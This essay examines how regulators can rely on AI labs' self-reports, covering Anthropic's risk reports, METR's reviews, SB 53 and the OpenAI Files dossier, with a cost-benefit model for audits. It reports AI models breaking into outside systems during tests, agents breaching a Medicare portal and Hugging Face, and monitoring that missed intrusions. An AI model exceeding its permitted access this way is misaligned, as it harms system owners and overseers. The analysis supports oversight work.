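Nuclear inspectors can measure a reactor's leaks, and drug inspectors can ask a factory for its laboratory notebooks. The officials and researchers who oversee AI labs rarely have such powers. They depend more on what the labs choose to tell them, so they have reason to care whether a lab's chief executive is honest. But a dossier helps them only if it changes what they do, which depends on how many of the lab's claims they could check without it.

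### Where oversight rests on a lab's word

A risk report is a lab's own argument about how dangerous its models are. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months, and the August 2026 report was 186 pages long, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). In that report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would tamper with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

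METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither, and its comments changed none of their conclusions. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A regulator who saw only the public version would have overestimated that monitoring.

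Anthropic gave METR much more access for its next project, including to internal metrics and interviews with staff. But METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted. The public now has to trust METR rather than Anthropic about the redacted evidence, which is an improvement only if METR is more independent.

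Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked for the full text on 27 November. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Byrne (2026) replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. He has the better argument, because fear of helping competitors is a reason not to publish the evidence but a weak reason to keep it from a committee that promises not to publish it. If the company is worried about leaks, it could let members read the report in a room without taking copies.

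Incident notices depend on the lab's word in a different way, because a lab can report only the incidents it finds. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside systems three times during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had scanned about 141,000 test transcripts and missed some. The company found a fourth intrusion in August, not through its own search but while gathering transcripts that METR, an outside group, had requested. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude read the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no others of similar severity.

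OpenAI notified Australia about three months after one of its agents got into a Medicare data portal. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the breach happened in June and that the government learned of it in September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

Labs also write their own safety frameworks, which set out what they will do as their models become more capable, and they usually decide whether a model has reached a threshold. Outside testing is often voluntary. In September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. The refusal was not dishonest, and White's December letter describes continuing work with the UK's AI Security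 Institute, but the refusal shows how much oversight depends on the labs' consent. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the science committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still enough after OpenAI agents hacked the AI model-hosting site Hugging Face in July.

### One test for every lab

An overseer can easily call a distrusted lab's error a lie and a trusted lab's error a slip. Comparing each claim with what the lab's own records showed on the day it was made, whoever made it, can avoid this. A misstatement conflicts with those records. A delay means the lab told the truth later than it could have, when the recipient needed it sooner. Optimism means the evidence allowed several answers and the lab gave a favourable one. Optimism becomes deception if the lab leaves out doubts that it knows would matter to the recipient.

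| Episode | Best description on the public evidence | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report counted a missing survey answer as a "no" | Misstatement, apparently a mistake | A message showing that someone noticed before publication |
| Anthropic disclosed three intrusions in July when there had been four | Incomplete search, later corrected | A record that anyone knew of the fourth in July |
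| Anthropic's August report put its research speed-up below a factor of two | Optimism, with some private doubt left out | Drafts explaining the difference between the two versions |
| OpenAI told Australia in September about a breach in June | Delay of unknown length | The date on which OpenAI's staff first learned of the breach |
| OpenAI allegedly left staff warnings out of a reply to Congress | Unproved omission | The questions Congress had asked, and what the drafters knew |

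Anthropic surveyed staff on how far Claude Opus 4.6 could do their work, and used the answers to argue that the risk from automated research was very low. One answer was miscounted, but the error was small, and METR (2026) objected more to the survey's size and wording. METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence that had emerged since the report, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. A lab can therefore reach the right conclusion about a risk without giving regulators good evidence for it.

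The August report is a harder case. Anthropic's policy sets a threshold at AI doubling the pace of the company's progress, so the difference between a speed-up of 1.9 and one of 2.1 matters a great deal. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares the report's public and private versions. The public version put the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold by mid-July.

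In Anthropic's favour, its public sentence matched its central estimate, it acknowledged in the report that its confidence in that assessment was reduced, and it gave METR the version that exposed the difference. But someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" would not guess how close the estimate was. The sentence resembles a palter, a true statement that misleads. Drafts and messages would show whether anyone intended this, but no outsider has published them.

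Later events don't show what Anthropic's staff believed in August. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who concluded from the November assessment that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. On 10 November the company announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on what it expected from future models.

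Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the intrusions were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration rather than as evidence of misaligned goals. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, criticised the letter. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company later withdrew this explanation and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that the episode could have been handled better. Whether the original letter was careless or worse depends on how much of the inquiry into the models' behaviour Anthropic had finished when it wrote.

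An overseer needs to know when each company discovered a breach, based on a log or message rather than a press statement. If OpenAI's staff found the Medicare breach in June, they kept a government uninformed for three months, but if they found it in September, the fault lies in their monitoring. The fourth Anthropic intrusion took place in January and became public in September, but Anthropic says it found the intrusion in August. Counting only from the date of each event would make Anthropic look worse than OpenAI because the interval was longer.

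### California's rule on false statements

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve certain dangers, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

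Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and not mislead people about whether they do. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for the penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is tiny compared with these companies' spending on computers.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable under the circumstances. A lab that sincerely but unreasonably believed its model was safe would have no defence, though it probably would not be liable for fraud. A ruling against a lab would therefore not show that anyone lied. The exception does protect reasonable optimism, so a dispute over wording like Anthropic's would be about whether it was reasonable to leave out the private doubts.

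SB 53 does much less about delay. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But an incident counts only if it involves physical injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. The Medicare breach probably doesn't meet this definition.

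Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a substantial danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports with their officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a protected report probably contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The rules don't protect conversations with journalists or outside research groups.

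In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, made the first well-known accusation under the law, alleging that OpenAI had broken it by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. According to the watchdog, the framework required extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour for any model with that rating, and OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied. It interpreted the rule as applying only to models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and said its tests and internal experts had found that this one could not. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, so a complaint can fail there without the public learning why.

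This is a dispute about what a rule means, and internal records could do a lot to resolve it. If emails from before the release show that OpenAI's staff already read the rule the way the company now does, the company has a good claim to have acted in good faith. That claim is much weaker if the reading first appears after someone noticed the missing safeguards.

### The OpenAI Files

Eight months before that complaint, the Midas Project and another nonprofit, the Tech Oversight Project, published a dossier, *The OpenAI Files*. Nolan (2025) reports in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* that they compiled it from legal complaints, social media posts, news reports and open letters. Much of the material was already public. The nonprofits called the dossier the most comprehensive collection of documented concerns about OpenAI's governance, the integrity of its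 leaders and its culture. They said that none of OpenAI's competitors had funded or directed their work. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Anyone can check a dossier made from public sources, which is a large advantage over Ilya Sutskever's private memo. But its compilers looked for concerns, so readers can't learn from it how often OpenAI's leaders were candid. It also contains several reports of the same events. For example, Mira Murati's and Sutskever's doubts about Altman appear in the press coverage, in lawsuits that cite the coverage, and in commentary on both. Several of the critics Nolan mentions had joined or founded competitors, including Dario and Daniela Amodei and Jan Leike, who all went to Anthropic.

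The dossier works best as an index of events to investigate and the people who were present. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint is much stronger evidence, even though one of the same groups wrote it, because it compares one rule with one release and OpenAI could answer it point by point. It is also useful regardless of what anyone thinks of Altman.

### What officials have asked for

Officials have used material like this mainly as a reason to request documents. On 8 May 2026, during the Musk trial, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. It asked for a briefing on the audit committee that reviews OpenAI executives' conflicts, and for documents on that committee and on OpenAI's conflict-of-interest policies back to 2015. The House committee's chairman, James Comer, cited a reported proposal by Altman that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion,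 a fusion company in which Altman had invested $375 million. The deal would have raised Helion's value more than sixfold.

Almost every factual claim in the letter comes from a news report, including its explanation of why the board dismissed Altman in 2023. Congress is entitled to ask questions on that basis, but a later dossier could quote the letter as if the committee had established these claims itself, rather than taken them from the Wall Street Journal. The request for policies and committee minutes was sensible, because they would show which interests Altman had declared and when.

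Four days later, ten state attorneys general led by Montana's Austin Knudsen asked the SEC to examine OpenAI's filings closely when the company sells shares to the public. Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI's Public Offering* (2026) reports their argument that state pension funds would probably have to buy the shares, and that investors needed to know about deals between OpenAI and companies in which Altman has a stake. The SEC can examine the filings without deciding whether Altman is honest. A share offering puts the company's claims into a registration statement, and buyers can sue over a material falsehood in it without proving that anyone intended it.

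In June a coalition of attorneys general asked OpenAI for information on a wide range of subjects, and the company said it was cooperating (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General*, 2026). After the Hugging Face hack, fifteen Republican attorneys general told Altman to preserve records (Mack, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*, 2026). Officials can demand preservation without accusing anyone, and the demand makes it very hard for a company to claim later that it had not expected litigation when its chats disappeared. Such a demand may be the most useful thing an official can do while the evidence is still thin.

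Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, reports that twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman on 29 October about alleged retaliation against three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with a researcher at Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group. OpenAI said it dismissed them for breaking its rules on sensitive information, not for raising concerns. The researchers said they had never shared confidential information with anyone outside the company.

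The lawmakers were right to ask what the three researchers had shared and with whom, but if the messages are gone, the answer may depend on the recollections of people with opposing interests. SB 53 may not protect the researchers either, even if they were raising serious dangers, because it doesn't cover disclosures to an outside group. This gap matters for oversight because outside experts are often best able to judge whether an employee's worry is justified.

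Casar's group, citing The New York Times, also wrote that two employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The lawmakers complained that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the warnings. That omission would be serious if the earlier letter included a question about warnings, but less telling if its questions covered only what happened in July. Either way, the employees' original messages would be better evidence than another exchange of letters.

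### Four views of what a leader's honesty is worth

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley hold that a leader's honesty is central because everyone else who oversees the company depends on what that person tells them. In a 2024 podcast interview, Toner said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, so directors could not know how well those processes were working. OpenAI's leadership disputes her account of the period. If she is right, a dossier about small lies also concerns safety, since the same person controls what the board hears about small matters and about safety.

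Toner and McCauley's argument is strongest inside a company, where directors can't recheck everything and the chief executive decides what they see. It is weaker for a regulator, because a dishonest chief executive's successor would have the same commercial reasons to understate a risk. Toner and McCauley seem to accept this. They concluded in The Economist that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and called for governments to regulate, which would be necessary even if every chief executive were honest.

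OpenAI's board, in contrast, treated the WilmerHale review as settling the matter. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers wrote in The Economist that they did not accept Toner and McCauley's claims, citing the firm's documents and interviews. Finality has some value, because a company can't run if it has to investigate the same accusations every year, and an executive whom an inquiry has cleared should be able to rely on that.

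The WilmerHale review should settle only what it decided, and OpenAI published no WilmerHale finding on any individual accusation. A board's confidence in its chief executive also can't bind a regulator. In February 2020, Barclays said its directors believed Jes Staley had been sufficiently transparent with the bank about Epstein and had their full confidence. Five years later, a tribunal that had read his emails upheld his ban. If OpenAI wants the review to settle the accusations, it could publish a finding on each one with the supporting documents, leaving out witnesses' names where necessary.

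Another view is that overseers should verify what labs do rather than have to trust anyone. Amodei argued in September 2026 that each leading lab should give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as regulators place supervisors inside banks. He called this the key step in making commitments to slow AI development verifiable, and said Anthropic would do it regardless of its competitors. Gyges (2026) answers in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is the wrong body for this because it has too few staff, shares an office building with employees of AI labs and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. An accountant with equivalent personal ties would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

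The objection about authority is the most serious, because Anthropic can ask METR to leave in a way that a bank can't ask its supervisor to. The objection about ties is fair in principle, but METR has since published reviews that contradicted Anthropic on an important threshold, so friendship evidently didn't stop it from disagreeing. METR can't, however, force the company to let anyone else see why METR disagreed. Mowshowitz has backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would solve this problem in the United States without relying on the company's goodwill.

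Where a claim can be checked, relying on verification is the best of the four views, because the result doesn't depend on the speaker's character. An evaluator can rerun a test or compare a public report with a private one, but can't easily discover an incident the lab never logged, and can't check a promise about next year. Someone also has to decide whether to believe the evaluator.

OpenAI has also argued that its critics may be working for its rivals. In 2025 it used the Musk lawsuit to subpoena several nonprofits, including the Midas Project, and its strategy chief, Jason Kwon, said publicly that the company wanted to know who was funding them. The concern is plausible, since Musk owns a competing lab, Sutskever and Murati run others, and a dossier takes little effort to make compared with the damage it can do. A language model can now search years of public statements for apparent contradictions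 in an afternoon. If every lab's opponents can produce such a file, the existence of one is almost no evidence of deception.

Excluding dossiers compiled by rivals would go too far, because few people understand a frontier lab from the inside without having worked at one, and many of them leave to join or found another. A rival's motives affect which documents it includes, but not the contents of genuine ones. An overseer can ask the compiler to disclose funding and competing interests, ask the lab for the surrounding records, and then give little weight to who sent the file. Subpoenaing small nonprofits is a worse way to discover motives, because the legal costs may also discourage honest critics.

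### When a dossier justifies a check

Suppose a lab tells a regulator that its new model can't help a novice make a weapon. Checking the claim would cost $5 million and would always expose a falsehood in time to prevent any loss. Relying on a false claim would cost $100 million. Checking is worthwhile if the chance that the claim is false is more than 5%, because the expected loss is then more than the cost of checking.

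| Loss from relying on a false claim | Chance that the claim is false | Expected loss without a check | Cost of a check | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% (no dossier) | 2 | 5 | No |
| 100 | 10% (with dossier) | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 2% (no dossier) | 20 | 5 | Yes |
| 1,000 | 10% (with dossier) | 100 | 5 | Yes |

With a loss of 100, the dossier changes the decision. Raising the chance that the claim is false from 2% to 10% takes a likelihood ratio of about 5.4, but the regulator only needs it to pass 5%, which takes a ratio of about 2.6. The bitter former colleague's five stories about the invented chief executive had a combined ratio of 4. If they were as relevant to this claim, they would raise the chance to about 7.5%, which justifies a check. The claim would still be true more than nine times out of ten, so the regulator would have no grounds to punish the lab or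 announce that it had lied.

If the loss is 1,000, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of falsehood exceeds 0.5%. An ordinary lab, at 2%, is well above that threshold, so the regulator should check every lab, including those with admired leaders. The dossier makes the check more valuable but doesn't change the decision. The disasters people fear from advanced AI would cause losses far greater than a thousand times the price of an audit, so the larger figure is probably the better guide for claims about catastrophic risk.

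The example makes checking look easier than it is. If a check exposed only one falsehood in five, at 2% it would prevent 4 of the expected loss of 20, which is less than the check costs. At 10% it would prevent 20. A dossier therefore matters more when checks are poor, and METR's doubts about its own methods suggest that some checks are poor. Improving the check is better where possible, because a regulator that relies on dossiers will miss any dishonest lab whose former staff have kept quiet.

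Regulators have limited money and staff, so a dossier can help them decide which claims to check. Suppose four labs make ten claims each, the regulator can check ten claims in total, and a dossier has raised the chance that any given claim is false to 10% for one lab, while it remains 2% for the others. Ten random checks would find 0.4 false claims on average, while checking all ten of that lab's claims would find one. But the other three labs would then learn that nobody will check them, so the regulator should keep some checks to use at random among them. Seven checks on the lab with the dossier and three on the others would still find about 0.76 false claims.

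Dossiers are needed for less once routine checks exist. They can identify a witness, a date or a missing document that an ordinary audit would never have looked for, as the anonymous tip did at McDonald's. They can justify reopening a check that the lab has passed, if the new material suggests that the lab chose what the evaluators saw. They are also sometimes the only evidence of what model tests cannot show, such as whether an executive told the directors about a warning before they approved a launch. In that case the regulator should ask for the warning and the board papers, with their dates, and let the executive respond to the findings before drawing any conclusion about them.
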